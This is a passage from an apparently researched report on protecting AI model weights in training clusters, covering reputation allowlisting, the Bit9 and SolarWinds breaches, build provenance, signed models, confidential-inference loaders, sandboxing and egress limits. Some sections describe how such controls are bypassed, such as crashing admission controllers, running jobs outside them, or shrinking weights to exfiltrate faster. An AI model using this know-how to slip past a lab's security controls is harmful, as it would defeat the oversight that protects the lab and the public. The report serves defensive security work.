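Google had to make separate arrangements for programmers because their compilers produce new files all day. Programmers who found Lockdown mode too onerous could ask to switch to Monitor mode. Administrators could also "bless" a compiler, which allowed everything it produced to run on the same machine. In North Pole Security's current version of Santa, such approvals last six months. But an intruder who can use the compiler can turn malicious source code into an approved program. Approving programs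 only on the machine that compiled them is also a problem for clusters, where a build server usually compiles a program that thousands of other machines will run.

### How much a score can tell

There is less independent evidence about reputation than about malware scanners, and much of the favourable evidence comes from the companies that run the services. Rajab and colleagues reported accuracy close to 99% and about 5 million malicious downloads detected each month, but they were Google employees evaluating Google's system. The system was also rating what the public downloads, which includes a lot of popular software.

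Trend Micro's *Exploring the Long Tail of (Malicious) Software Downloads* examined 1,791,803 downloaded files, and its researchers could classify fewer than 17% of them as benign or malicious, even two years after the files first appeared. Most of the rest had each been downloaded by only one or a few machines, yet more than 69% of machines had downloaded at least one unknown file. A strict default-deny rule relying on a reputation service that knew no more than these researchers would have interrupted most users at some point.

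The service has little evidence about a rare file beyond its signature and scan results. *AI ATAC 1* (2023), an independent test of commercial malware detectors, found that tools relying on known signatures caught only about 4% of malware that nobody had seen before. Tools based on machine learning caught about ten times as much but still missed more than half. Many of the products recognised only Windows programs and perhaps Office documents, so they would be of little use on a Linux node. Scan results improve with time, but slowly. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of how criminals deliver malware, notes that VirusTotal can take months or years to flag a malicious file.

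Attackers have also found ways to earn or borrow a good reputation. Researchers at the security company Elastic bypassed Smart App Control and SmartScreen, Microsoft's check on downloads, using signed malware and methods they called reputation hijacking and reputation tampering. ITPro Today's *Attackers Use Multiple Techniques to Bypass Reputation-Based Security* quotes one of them, Joe Desimone, who called such systems "a powerful layer for blocking commodity malware" but said that an attacker could bypass them with some care. An intelligence service that wants model weights will be careful enough to do so.

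### A lab with 5,000 new builds a day

An AI lab's build servers might produce 5,000 new program files a day. Each file's digest is new to the reputation service, its prevalence outside the lab is zero, and it is only a few minutes old. If the lab signs the file, the signature shows only that it came from the lab, which the lab already knows. A clean scan adds little, because scanners do poorly on new malware. The service will therefore rate nearly all 5,000 files as unknown, and default-deny will block them. Reviewing each file for two minutes would take about 167 hours a day, or the full working day of 21 administrators.

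The lab could keep its own reputation scores instead. Trellix's *Reputation values received from sources* describes a product that tracks a company's own trust level for each program alongside the vendor's. But on a cluster, a program being common locally is weak evidence that it is safe, because the scheduler may start the same new program on a thousand nodes at once, and a malicious build would then look common within a minute.

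A GPU driver that the manufacturer released six months ago should score well, because hundreds of thousands of machines run the identical file, its signature is valid, and scanners have had half a year to find something wrong. But Microsoft's ISG doesn't approve Windows kernel drivers, so an administrator must write a rule for them. ISG also works only on Windows, so a lab would need another service for its Linux nodes.

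Public Python packages are somewhere in between. Many users share the same digest for a prebuilt copy of PyTorch. If the lab compiles PyTorch for its own hardware, the digest will normally be unique to that lab, even though the source code is the same. The table applies this reasoning to the main components.

| Component | What a reputation service can know | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary apps on staff laptops | Publisher, age and prevalence | Automatic approval |
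| Operating-system packages from a public distributor | The same, if the service covers Linux | Automatic approval into the node image, after testing |
| GPU and network drivers | The same | A second opinion; engineers approve each version explicitly |
| Ready-built public Python packages | Age and prevalence; often no useful publisher signature | Approval after a waiting period |
| Public packages the lab compiles itself | Almost nothing | None |
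| In-house programs and training scripts | Almost nothing | None |
| Firmware updates | Sometimes prevalence | A check on the download, before anyone installs it |
| GPU kernels compiled during a run | Nothing | None |

Reputation can therefore reduce the work of approving outside software, which makes up most of a node's operating system, but not the work of approving software that researchers write themselves.

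### The Bit9 breach

In 2012 attackers found a way to run malware on Bit9 customers' machines that were supposed to block it. *Hidden Lynx* (Doherty, Gegeny and colleagues, 2013), a report from the security company Symantec, gives the fullest account and attributes the attack to a group of professional hackers for hire.

That summer the group was trying to infect American defence contractors through a watering-hole attack, in which attackers take over a website their targets visit. The first phase ended on 10 July, when Microsoft fixed the browser flaw it relied on. Doherty and colleagues think the group had realised by then that some of its targets were using Bit9, and that it attacked Bit9 for this reason.

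Bit9 had not installed its own product on one of its public web servers. The attackers broke into that server by SQL injection (sending database commands through a website that fails to filter them out) and installed a hidden backdoor called HiKit. They took over at least two user accounts and used them to log in to a virtual machine that held one of Bit9's code-signing certificates. KrebsOnSecurity's *Malware Found Matches Code Used Vs. Defense Contractors in 2012* (2013) adds that Bit9 hadn't actively used this certificate since January 2012. But the certificate was still valid, and an employee had restarted the virtual machine in July.

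The attackers copied malicious files to Bit9's virtual machine, signed them there and took the signed versions away, though news reports called this a stolen certificate. SecurityWeek's *Malware Attack Linked to Bit9 Hack, Researchers Say* quotes a post by Bit9's technical chief, Harry Sverdlove, who counted 32 such files, many of them scripts. Keeping the key in tamper-resistant hardware would have stopped the attackers from copying it, but not necessarily from using it on a machine that had permission to sign.

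The first signed Trojan dates from 13 July. Over three days from 16 July, the group offered it through the watering-hole site and broke into three organisations that Bit9 was protecting. Their machines accepted the Trojan because Bit9's software trusted Bit9 as a publisher by default, so it would run anything Bit9 had signed (KrebsOnSecurity, 2013). The default let the software install its own updates, but it also let in a Trojan that was three days old and existed almost nowhere else.

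An outside party that wasn't a customer alerted Bit9 to the breach on 29 January 2013, 200 days after the first signature. The virtual machine had been offline from August to December, which may have limited the damage. Bit9 revoked the certificate, obtained a new one and prepared an update to block files carrying the old signature, as CRN's *Bit9 Admits Systems Breach, Stolen Code-Signing Certificates* reported. Bit9 also installed its product on all its own servers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The biter bit*.

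Bit9's chief executive, Patrick Morley, blamed an "operational oversight". He wrote that the company had "failed to install our own product on a handful of computers", and he found no sign of a fault in the product. Sverdlove told KrebsOnSecurity that "this wasn't a campaign against us, it was a campaign using us". Morley's explanation probably accounts for the break-in, since an allowlist on the web server might well have blocked HiKit, but it doesn't explain why a machine that Bit9 had stopped using for signing still held a valid signing certificate, or why customers' machines accepted a Bit9 signature without further checks.

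The case supports both sides of the argument about reputation. File reputation didn't fail here, because Bit9's signature took precedence over it. Also requiring some age or prevalence would have stopped the Trojan, but it would have delayed every genuine Bit9 update too. Later versions of the product still offer the same shortcut. VMware recommends approving files by publisher reputation because this admits new files that have no reputation of their own, although customers can exclude particular publishers. An AI developer should be wary of the option for any vendor whose software runs on every node, because anyone with that vendor's signing key could then get files approved across the whole cluster.

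### Isolated networks, revealing lookups and poisoned releases

A cluster that holds valuable weights may have no internet connection, in which case its nodes can't query a cloud service. Microsoft advises against using the ISG on devices without regular internet access. In Carbon Black's product, a machine that loses contact with the company's server may block a file even though the service rates it highly.

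The usual answer is a local mirror, a server inside the network that holds copies of approved packages. Engineers download new packages to a separate machine outside the network, check their reputation there, and copy those that pass to the mirror. The nodes install only from the mirror, so they never need to contact the reputation service. Carbon Black's design also limits outside contact, because only the customer's central server connects to the cloud. But VMware notes that turning the service on also gives the vendor access to that server for remote diagnostics. Customers can opt out of groups of features, and a lab with secrets to protect should opt out of remote diagnostics.

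Lookups can also give information away. A digest of public software identifies the exact version, so anyone with access to the records could see which known flaws a lab hasn't patched. A digest of an unknown file doesn't reveal its contents, but the number of unknown digests might suggest how busy the lab's researchers are. According to VMware, Carbon Black also submits newly discovered files for threat analysis automatically when its service is switched on, and a lab would want to exclude its own builds. A mirror helps here too, because lookups then reveal which packages the lab has considered but not which machines run them. For common programs, the lab can avoid the query by downloading a list of known digests, such as the one in NIST's National Software Reference Library, and searching it locally.

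The hardest objection is that a popular package's reputation rests on its earlier releases. If an attacker takes over the maintainer's account, the next release may be malicious, and thousands of users may install it before anyone notices. A service that trusts the publisher will approve the release at once, while one that rates each file will be more cautious because the new file has no history. But a new release of a popular package can become common within hours.

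The lab can address this with a waiting period, refusing any release younger than, say, seven days in the hope that someone else will find the problem first. Some package managers, including uv for Python, can already ignore releases newer than a chosen date. In an attack that Kaspersky investigated, criminals replaced the installers of CPU-Z, a popular hardware-monitoring tool, for less than 24 hours. Kaspersky identified more than 150 victims, including manufacturers and telecommunications companies. Waiting a day and then downloading a fresh copy would have spared them.

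A waiting period would not have helped Bit9's customers, because the signed malware went unnoticed for more than six months. Waiting works when many people receive the same malicious file and some of them look closely. An attacker who wants one lab's weights can write code that does nothing until it detects that lab's network, so other users have nothing to report. Waiting also delays security fixes, so a lab will need a way to let urgent ones through. An attacker who controls a package can then describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

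## The case for trusting the build process: signed containers and provenance

A reputation service can't rate the 5,000 files that a lab's build servers produce each day, but the lab knows that its own engineers wrote the source code and its own servers compiled it. Google and the engineers who write supply-chain standards argue that the lab should approve the build process instead of the individual files. Under this policy, even a minute-old file may run if a colleague has reviewed its source code and a trusted server has built it.

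SLSA, the public framework that RAND cites for provenance, states the principle as "trust platforms, verify artifacts". Security engineers closely examine a few systems, such as the code repository and the build service, and software then checks that each file came from those systems. The manual work stays roughly the same whether the build service produces 50 files a day or 50,000, but a flaw in one of the trusted systems can affect every file.

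Requiring a signed build record as well as a valid signature would probably have protected Bit9's customers. The malicious files had a genuine Bit9 signature, but Bit9's build servers never made them, so customers' machines would have rejected them unless the attackers had also found a way to forge the record.

### How Google checks jobs on Borg

Borg schedules jobs on Google's internal clusters, which have up to tens of thousands of machines each. Before Borg starts a job, it runs a check called BAB, which Google describes in *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024. BAB is meant to stop one employee, or someone using that employee's account, from reaching user data by running their own code. When Google (2019) announced the system, it said BAB had reduced insider risk, but the paper gives no figures.

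Every Borg job runs under a service identity, which determines what data it can read. The team that owns the service writes a policy for that identity, and any change to the policy needs a review. By default, the policy requires that:

- Google can trace the container image to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months
- an engineer has submitted the code to a specified place in Google's repository, which generally means that another engineer has reviewed it
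- the job's configuration, including its command-line options, has gone through the same process.

The rule about configuration is needed because an employee acting alone could otherwise copy data without changing any reviewed code. For example, they could turn on a debugging option that makes a reviewed program copy everything it reads to a file.

When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller checks with BAB whether the job meets the policy. If it does, the controller issues the certificate that the job uses to prove its identity to other services, and Borg starts the job. If it doesn't, Borg rejects the job, even if the person who submitted it is otherwise authorised to run that service.

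BAB also has a monitoring mode that checks running jobs against the current policy at least once a day and notifies the owners of any that break it. This covers the few services that have opted out of blocking, and jobs that passed at launch under an older policy.

In an outage, engineers may need to run a fix that nobody has reviewed. Borg will run it if they set an emergency flag and write a justification. BAB logs the job with a snapshot of its code and alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service. An intruder could use the flag too, but would set off the alert. For a job that can read model weights, an alert may come too late, so an AI developer might want a second person to approve the override.

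Google has not solved the problem for research code. It names "iterative development of machine learning code" as a case that doesn't suit human review before deployment, and says only that it uses alternative controls there. It also lets development jobs run with fewer controls if they have no access to sensitive data. An AI lab could do the same, but many of its experiments need the model weights, which are sensitive.

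Adopting BAB was also easier for Google than it would be for most companies. Nearly all its teams already used one repository, one review process and one build system, so BAB changed their daily work little. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), who work at Google Cloud, still presented Binary Authorization as the company's practice in November 2025.

### SLSA's build levels

Google put the main ideas of BAB into SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) so that other organisations could use them. SLSA's *Build* track grades how hard it is to fake a file's provenance.

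| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | Nothing |
| Build L1 | A build record exists, possibly unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version |
| Build L2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Changes to the file after the build |
| Build L3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build, by insiders or with stolen credentials |

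Isolation matters because builds share resources. Compiling a large framework takes a long time, so build services often keep earlier results in a cache. In an example from SLSA, an attacker compiles a program's login check with an option that makes it always succeed, and leaves the result in the cache. A later, legitimate build uses that result, but the build's record lists only clean source code. At Build L3, the service has to prevent this, for instance by labelling each cached result with all of its inputs.

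Even Build L3 doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the build service itself. A file's level also doesn't depend on the levels of the packages inside it, so an AI developer could reach Build L3 for its training container without checking the origin of the hundreds of public packages it includes. RAND's SL4 would address this by requiring Level 3 for all software, but a lab would struggle to find that many packages with the necessary records.

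The build track also takes the source code as given. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), adds a separate track for how people write, review and store source code. Its highest level requires two people to agree to every change, including changes that automated accounts propose. Without this rule, someone who controls both a personal account and a bot could approve their own work. A lab that gives AI agents repository accounts has the same problem.

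### Sigstore's signatures and log

A company that signs its builds with a long-lived key must protect that key for years, and Bit9 showed how easily such a key can be forgotten. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, lets a build service sign without a long-lived key. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes Sigstore's main parts as an identity check, a signature and a public log.

The build service proves its identity through OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "sign in with" buttons. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links a newly made key to that identity and expires after about ten minutes. The service signs the file's digest and discards the key. Sigstore records the signature in a public log where any alteration can be detected. The verifier checks the signature and the identity, and confirms that the log entry was made while the certificate was valid.

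A company can monitor the log for signatures that somebody else has made in its name. But a public log would show outsiders how often a lab builds software and perhaps what it calls its projects, so a secretive lab would run a private log instead. An isolated cluster can still check signatures, because Sigstore can package the proof of a log entry with the signature.

### Admission control in Kubernetes

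In Kubernetes, an open-source container scheduler, every normal request to start a container goes to a central API server. The server checks that the user has permission, then passes the request to admission controllers. Some can edit the request, and others can only accept or reject it. A controller that enforces provenance fetches the image's signed record and compares it with the cluster's policy.

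Google sells such a controller to its cloud customers. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* explains that user permissions alone are not enough, because an authorised developer could deploy a test version by accident or skip the tests in a hurry. The controller needs signed images, and Shopify wrote a service called Voucher to sign them. Each build pipeline automatically sends Voucher the location of its new image, and Voucher runs security checks and signs the image according to the results. Because Voucher does the signing, other teams don't have to look after signing keys.

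Administrators must decide whether Kubernetes should reject or admit requests when the admission controller stops working. Rejecting them means one fault can prevent all new jobs from starting, but admitting them gives an intruder a reason to crash the controller. Someone with root access to a node can also start a container there directly, bypassing the API server. Clusters therefore also need controls in the node's operating system.

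### A training container from commit to start

Suppose a researcher wants to change how the learning rate falls during a training run. Under a strict provenance rule, the change goes through these steps:

1. Commit. She saves the edited script to the lab's repository under her own account.
2. Review. A colleague reads the change and approves that exact version. If she edits it again, the approval lapses.
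3. Build. The build service fetches the approved commit, installs the packages it lists and assembles a container image on a clean virtual machine.
4. Digest. The service computes the digest of the image's manifest, a short file that lists the digest of every layer in the image.
5. Signed provenance. The service signs a record that names the digest, the repository, the commit, the build instructions and itself as the builder.
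6. Admission. She submits a job for 512 nodes. The controller checks that the signature belongs to the lab's build service, that the digest matches the image, and that the repository, branch and build options are the expected ones.
7. Start. Each node downloads the image with that digest, checks it and runs it.

Much of the protection comes from comparing the provenance record with expected values. If an engineer built the image from her own unreviewed copy of the repository, the build service would still sign an accurate record, but the controller would reject the image because the record names the wrong repository. SLSA recommends rejecting any build option that the verifier doesn't recognise, since one unusual compiler flag can change what a program does.

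All of this except the colleague's review can happen automatically in minutes. A later section discusses whether there are enough colleagues to review everything.

Researchers usually refer to an image by a tag such as "latest", which the image's owner can move to a different image. If the controller checks "latest" at 10:00 and someone moves the tag at 10:01, the nodes may download an image that nobody has checked. Even without an attacker, if a node fails on the twelfth day of a run, its replacement could start a newer image than the other 511 nodes are using. The controller should look up the tag once, check the image it points to, and replace the tag in the job request with that image's digest.

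Pinning the digest doesn't control code that the container downloads after it starts. Many research scripts begin by installing a Python package from the internet. The image's provenance is still accurate, but it doesn't cover the new package, and the admission controller ran its checks before the package was downloaded. SLSA treats software that a program loads at run time as a separate product with its own risks. The host checks described earlier might stop a compiled program, but they usually won't stop a Python file.

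The lab can avoid most of this by building every package into the image and cutting off the job's internet access. If researchers must install packages during a job, the lab can limit them to an internal mirror and require a known digest for each package. Scripts on shared storage need the same controls, because a reviewed container that runs whatever is in a researcher's home folder gives little protection.

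### Slurm jobs that skip the check

Many training clusters use Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing and doesn't require containers. A researcher submits a shell script, Slurm's controller finds free nodes, and an agent on each node runs the script with the researcher's permissions. The script can start a program the researcher compiled a minute earlier. The job never passes through a Kubernetes admission controller. Running Slurm inside Kubernetes doesn't fix this, because Kubernetes then checks the container that holds the Slurm agent but not the jobs the agent starts.

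Slurm administrators can add a similar check with a submission plugin that rejects any job that doesn't name an approved container image by digest. Researchers can specify the image when they submit a job through Nvidia's Pyxis plugin. But the submission plugin checks only the request, and a script that runs outside the container can start anything else on the node, so the lab has to make sure that the script itself runs inside the approved container.

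Apptainer, a container tool common on supercomputers, can block images that lack a signature from a listed key. But if the node lets ordinary users create their own containers, a researcher can install a second copy of Apptainer without the restriction. To prevent this, the node's operating system would also have to block programs in home folders. Researchers also often debug failed runs through an interactive shell on a node, where they can enter any command. A lab could limit such sessions to nodes that have no access to protected weights, but some bugs would then be much harder to reproduce.

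### Signatures on models and datasets

A container's provenance covers the program but not the model weights it loads, which may be far larger than the container. Gan and Ghodsi cite the case of an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged the company's internal models. If the training job signs each model it saves, any program that later loads the model can check that nobody has changed the file since. The signature doesn't show that the training data was clean, and a signed pickle file can still contain harmful code.

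The practical obstacle is that computing the digest is slow, because standard tools read the whole file through the main processor in sequence. Gan and Ghodsi measured up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model with 1.6 billion parameters. At the same speed, a one-terabyte model would take about 50 minutes. Fast clusters can also move weights from storage straight into GPU memory, bypassing the main processor that would compute the digest.

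Sentry computes the digest on the GPU after the weights arrive there. It divides the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, computes thousands of digests in parallel and combines them in a tree, much as dm-verity does for a disk. PyTorch scatters a model's layers across GPU memory, so Gan and Ghodsi first tried copying them into one continuous area, which doubled the memory needed. Their better method reads each layer in place and needed only 54 MB extra for GPT2-XL, which takes up 8,623 MB.

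That method was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the standard tool on the main processor. The highest figure came from GPT2-XL with the SHA-3 digest algorithm. The gain was much smaller for the more common SHA-256, because modern processors have special instructions for it. Signing a single model digest took about 9 milliseconds. For datasets, Gan and Ghodsi measured how much of the data-loading time went on authentication, using small batches:

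| Dataset | Check on the main processor | Sentry |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 41% | 13% |
| HellaSwag (text) | 76% | 5% |

These results make routine checks look practical, but they come from small models. The largest was GPT2-XL, and a frontier model is hundreds of times bigger and spread over many GPUs. The comparison also somewhat overstates Sentry's advantage, because a lab could split a large model into pieces and check them on many ordinary processors at once. Sentry currently works only on Nvidia's GPUs.

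The design has security limits too. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the machine running the check is secure. An intruder with root access to that machine could skip the check. When Sentry signs a model, it copies the private key into GPU memory, where a lab would have to protect it from other code. For datasets, Sentry adds up digests as the data passes through and checks the signature only after the last batch. By then, the model has trained on any altered examples, and the lab would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

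### A loader that accepts only signed programs

A thief can't use encrypted weights without the key, so another way to enforce provenance is to keep the weights encrypted and give the key only to approved code. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) sketches such a system for serving models. Anthropic called it early research and did not say it was in use.

Most of the server software in this design is untrusted and can change often. A small program called the loader runs in a separate virtual machine, and only the loader can decrypt weights and send them to the accelerator. The loader looks like an accelerator to the rest of the server. It accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's secure build server, which signs only code that several engineers have reviewed.

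The loader must prove its identity before it can decrypt anything. A security chip measures each stage of the start-up process and produces an attestation. A separate key server checks the attestation and releases the decryption key only if the loader is running the reviewed code with debugging switched off. An intruder may be able to start their own program on the loader's server, but that program won't receive the key. Borg similarly withholds a certificate from a job that fails its policy.

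*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the accompanying white paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), recommends a loader that works with any model, so that it rarely has to change, and that contains as little outside software as possible. When engineers find a flaw in one version, they must fix it and also revoke that version's right to receive keys. Otherwise an attacker can start the old version, which still passes attestation, and exploit the flaw.

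The paper calls the build environment "an extremely fruitful target" because malicious code that enters there ends up next to the decrypted weights. It recommends reproducible builds, in which the same source always produces exactly the same file, so a second party can repeat the build and compare the results.

The design would let a lab change its serving software freely and review only the few programs that touch the weights. In June 2025, Anthropic still lacked a well-established way to share encrypted memory between a server and its accelerators. It also relied on its cloud providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines. A bug in a reviewed program could also leak weights, and Anthropic was considering an egress limit at the loader as a further safeguard.

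### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

In September 2019, attackers whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds, which makes network-management software called Orion. They inserted test code into Orion that autumn, and by February 2020 they had installed a program that detected when the build server was compiling Orion, swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the resulting software as usual, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded it before the attack was discovered in December 2020.

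Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to XZ Utils, a compression tool in most Linux systems, for more than two years and became a co-maintainer, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the original maintainer to hand over more control. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor that could let the attacker run commands through SSH, the usual tool for remote login. The harmful code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files, but the instructions that activated it were only in the archive that Linux distributions download to build their packages. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor because SSH logins were taking about half a second too long. By then it had reached test versions of several distributions, but not their main stable releases.

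| Check | SolarWinds | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's signature | Accepts the update | Accepts the release, because a real maintainer signed it |
| Review of the source repository | Finds nothing, because the repository was clean | Could find the test files, but they looked harmless |
| Build record from the publisher's own build service | Accepts, because the record names clean source code | Rejects an archive that a maintainer packed by hand |
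| Comparison of the release archive with the repository | Doesn't apply | Finds the extra instructions |
| Independent rebuild from the same source files | Finds a difference, if the second builder is clean | Finds nothing, because the archive was already malicious |
| A lab's record for a container that includes the software | Accepts | Accepts |

The last row is the most worrying for an AI developer. If a lab had built a training container with a backdoored version of XZ Utils, its own engineers would have reviewed their code, its build server would have signed an accurate record, and the cluster would have admitted the container.

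Supporters of provenance have a good answer to the SolarWinds attack. A lab can build important software on two separate systems and compare the results, so an attacker has to compromise both. SolarWinds later moved to parallel builds. This works only if the builds are reproducible, which according to SLSA is not easy for all software, and if the two systems don't share the flaw that let the attacker in. An AI lab could reasonably use parallel builds for the node image and the loader, which seldom change, and leave out daily experiments.

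Provenance checks are a partial defense against attacks like the one on XZ Utils. Under SLSA, a release archive that differs from the repository counts as a build and should have its own provenance. A distribution that enforced this would have rejected Jia Tan's archive. Jia Tan could then have put the activating instructions in the repository, where more people might have noticed them, though few were reading it closely. A simple comparison of archives with repositories would also have raised many false alarms, because ordinary release archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks.

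A build record can't show that a reviewer understood what they approved. SLSA's list of threats it does not address includes reviewers who collude, are deceived by an attacker, or approve without looking. A draft of the next version proposes a track for the risks of outside packages, which would help a lab measure its exposure. Build records can also speed up the response to a bad version of a package, because a lab that knows what went into each image can find every container that includes it. But SLSA doesn't require a complete list of dependencies, so the lab would have to keep one itself.

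Whoever was behind Jia Tan spent more than two years on a single compression tool, and a training container may include hundreds of packages with equally few maintainers. A lab can use fewer packages and rebuild the most important ones from source. It should still expect an approved container to eventually include malicious code, and limit in advance what the container can reach.

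## The case for confining code, and for combining both methods

Supporters of confinement prefer to decide in advance what each job may read, change and send, and to apply those limits to all code. If a job accepts no outside connections, for example, an attacker can't reach a backdoor like the one in XZ Utils.

Confinement also covers code that nobody could have approved beforehand. A block on network access applies equally to a script that a researcher edited a minute ago and one that an AI model wrote during training. Security staff examine one boundary, which rarely changes, instead of thousands of programs.

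Confining code is also default-deny, applied to actions instead of files. A job might be allowed only to read one dataset and write to one folder. In its discussion of CM-7(5), which Thiergart and colleagues reprint in their draft SL5 standard, NIST suggests extending authorisation beyond software to network ports, IP addresses and user actions.

### How supercomputing centres handle users' code

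Scientists often write their own programs to run on high-performance computing (HPC) systems, the large shared machines used for climate models and physics simulations. A computing centre that refused to run unapproved code would have to reject much of the work it exists to do.

NIST has had a working group on HPC security since 2016. Guo (2024), in *NIST High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*, listed the standard controls that the group's minutes describe as inapplicable or unreasonable for HPC systems. The list includes CM-7(5), with the comment "account for all software; impossible", and a ban on user-installed software, which would require administrators to monitor every node. The people who gave these opinions know the machines, but they may exaggerate because they would have to do the work.

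The draft *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025) then adapted NIST's control catalogue to supercomputers. It starts from the moderate baseline, which includes CM-7(5), but lets operators run users' own software if the machine's mission calls for it. NIST's reason is that users constantly bring in, write and compile programs, so staff would never finish updating the allowlist.

The draft relies on isolation instead. It divides a system into four zones:

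- Access zone: users log in here.
- Computing zone: users' jobs run here, on nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them.
- Management zone: administrators control the machine from here, and ordinary users can't enter.
- Data storage zone: users' jobs can read and write files, but users can't log in to the servers.

User code runs without administrator rights, and NIST suggests separating projects. Users keep their software in their own folders, outside the default locations that everyone's programs load from. The draft overlay limits SI-7, the general control on software integrity, to system software and firmware. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final overlay in May, and like the draft it adjusts 60 controls.

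The security company ShorePoint (2025) raised a possible compromise, an "approved" repository of software for HPC users, but left open how to build one. Such a repository could cover the tools that many researchers share, but not code that a researcher has just written.

NIST's guidance only partly suits an AI lab. The exemption depends on the machine's mission, so it doesn't cover a cluster that only serves a finished model. The zones also protect the storage servers better than the data on them. If a job has permission to read model weights, malicious code in that job can copy them, even though the job's owner can't log in to the server that stores them.

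Guo and Tomlinson point out that an AI data centre's access zone is also exposed to more attacks than a supercomputer's, because it handles requests to AI models and brings in external data. The programme of a workshop that NIST (2026) held in July included a talk by Lowell Wofford of Amazon Web Services called *Can AI live in the Walled Garden?*, on how security patterns differ between HPC and AI. An isolated research cluster can probably live in a walled garden, but one that also serves customers has to accept outside requests all day.

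### Containers, sandboxes and virtual machines

A sandbox is any environment that confines code. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much software the confined job shares with the rest of the machine. This matters because a flaw in the shared software may let the job escape.

All the containers on a node share one Linux kernel. The kernel shows each container only its own files, processes and network connections, and caps the memory and processor time each can use. Administrators can also block system calls (a program's requests to the kernel) that the job doesn't need. A virtual machine has its own operating system and runs on a hypervisor, a layer of software that divides up the hardware and gives an attacker fewer functions to probe than a full operating system does.

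| Method | What the job shares with other jobs | What an attacker has to break | Main drawback for AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user account | The operating system and most of its files | File permissions, or the Linux kernel | Weak separation between users |
| Container | The Linux kernel and usually the GPU driver | The Linux kernel, the driver or the container software | One flaw can expose the whole node |
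| Container with its own system-call layer, such as Google's gVisor | A much smaller part of the Linux kernel | The extra layer, then usually the Linux kernel too | Slower file access, limited GPU support |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and the hardware | The hypervisor or a virtual device | Slower to start, and harder to share one GPU |
| Separate physical machine | The network | The network boundary | Hardware sits idle between jobs |

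GPUs make confinement harder. A program in an ordinary container sends its requests to the GPU driver in the node's Linux kernel, and that driver is large and highly privileged. A lab can instead assign a whole GPU to a virtual machine and run the driver inside the virtual machine, so that an attacker who exploits the driver controls only that machine. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nobody clears the GPU's own memory after a job, the next user may be able to read what is left. NIST's overlay draft tells operators to clear the memory before reassigning the accelerator.

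Traffic on the fast network between nodes can also bypass controls in the operating system. As Guo notes, nodes can read and write one another's memory directly, and this traffic may never pass through the Linux kernel. A firewall in the kernel wouldn't filter it. A lab that relies on network isolation therefore has to divide the fast network at its switches or network cards too.

Code that doesn't need a GPU is much easier to confine. Suppose a lab trains a model on programming tasks, and the model writes 10,000 short programs an hour. The training job sends the text of each program to a separate group of machines that hold no weights. There, a new virtual machine with no network connection runs the program for up to 60 seconds, checks whether it passes the tests, and returns one number. The lab then deletes the virtual machine.

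Nobody has reviewed any of the 10,000 programs, but a malicious one would have nothing valuable within reach. What the virtual machine sends back could still be dangerous. If it could return a pickle file, for example, the program might run code on the training node when the training job opened the file. Limiting the output to a single number between 0 and 1 leaves far less room for an attack.

### Limits on outgoing data

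Training and inference jobs have to read the weights, so a lab can't confine these jobs in the same way. It can still limit how fast data leaves the network that holds the weights. This works because a frontier model's weights are very large and most of its outputs are small.

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so it takes about 22 hours to leave the network at 100 Mbit/s and about 93 days at 1 Mbit/s. An attacker can shorten this by storing each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the size and the transfer time to a quarter, but usually lowers the model's quality somewhat.

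| Egress limit | 1 TB of weights | The same weights at a quarter of the size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 6 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 23 days |

A low limit may give defenders weeks to notice and stop a theft. The limit must cover the whole boundary, because if ten connections each allow 1 Mbit/s, an attacker who can use all ten needs only about nine days to take the full terabyte. Defenders also have to watch totals over months, because a patient thief could take a small amount every day.

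A lab can't choose the limit freely, since customers' answers have to leave through the same boundary. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so 1 Mbit/s carries about 31,000 tokens a second before compression. A service that produces a million tokens a second would need about 32 Mbit/s, and at that speed a terabyte could leave in under three days. A thief would have to displace all the customers' answers to use the full capacity, and someone would notice. But if the limit leaves generous room for busy periods, the thief can use the spare capacity at night.

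Anthropic introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These limit the flow of data out of the environments that hold model weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The announcement did not include specific speeds. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had broken into much of its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. It also reported that setting the limits had the side benefit of forcing it to learn how data was leaving its internal systems.

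Anthropic's design depends partly on detection. If an attacker can make the theft look like normal traffic, or switch off the monitoring, only the limit remains, and Anthropic still considered that limit preliminary in May 2025. Guo and Tomlinson also mention rate-limited gateways, but only as an option for some high-security data centres.

An egress limit does little to protect small secrets. At 1 Mbit/s, an attacker could send out ten megabytes of research code in 80 seconds, and an encryption key in far less than a second. The limit doesn't prevent sabotage either, because an attacker can ruin a training run without sending anything out.

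### When confinement fails

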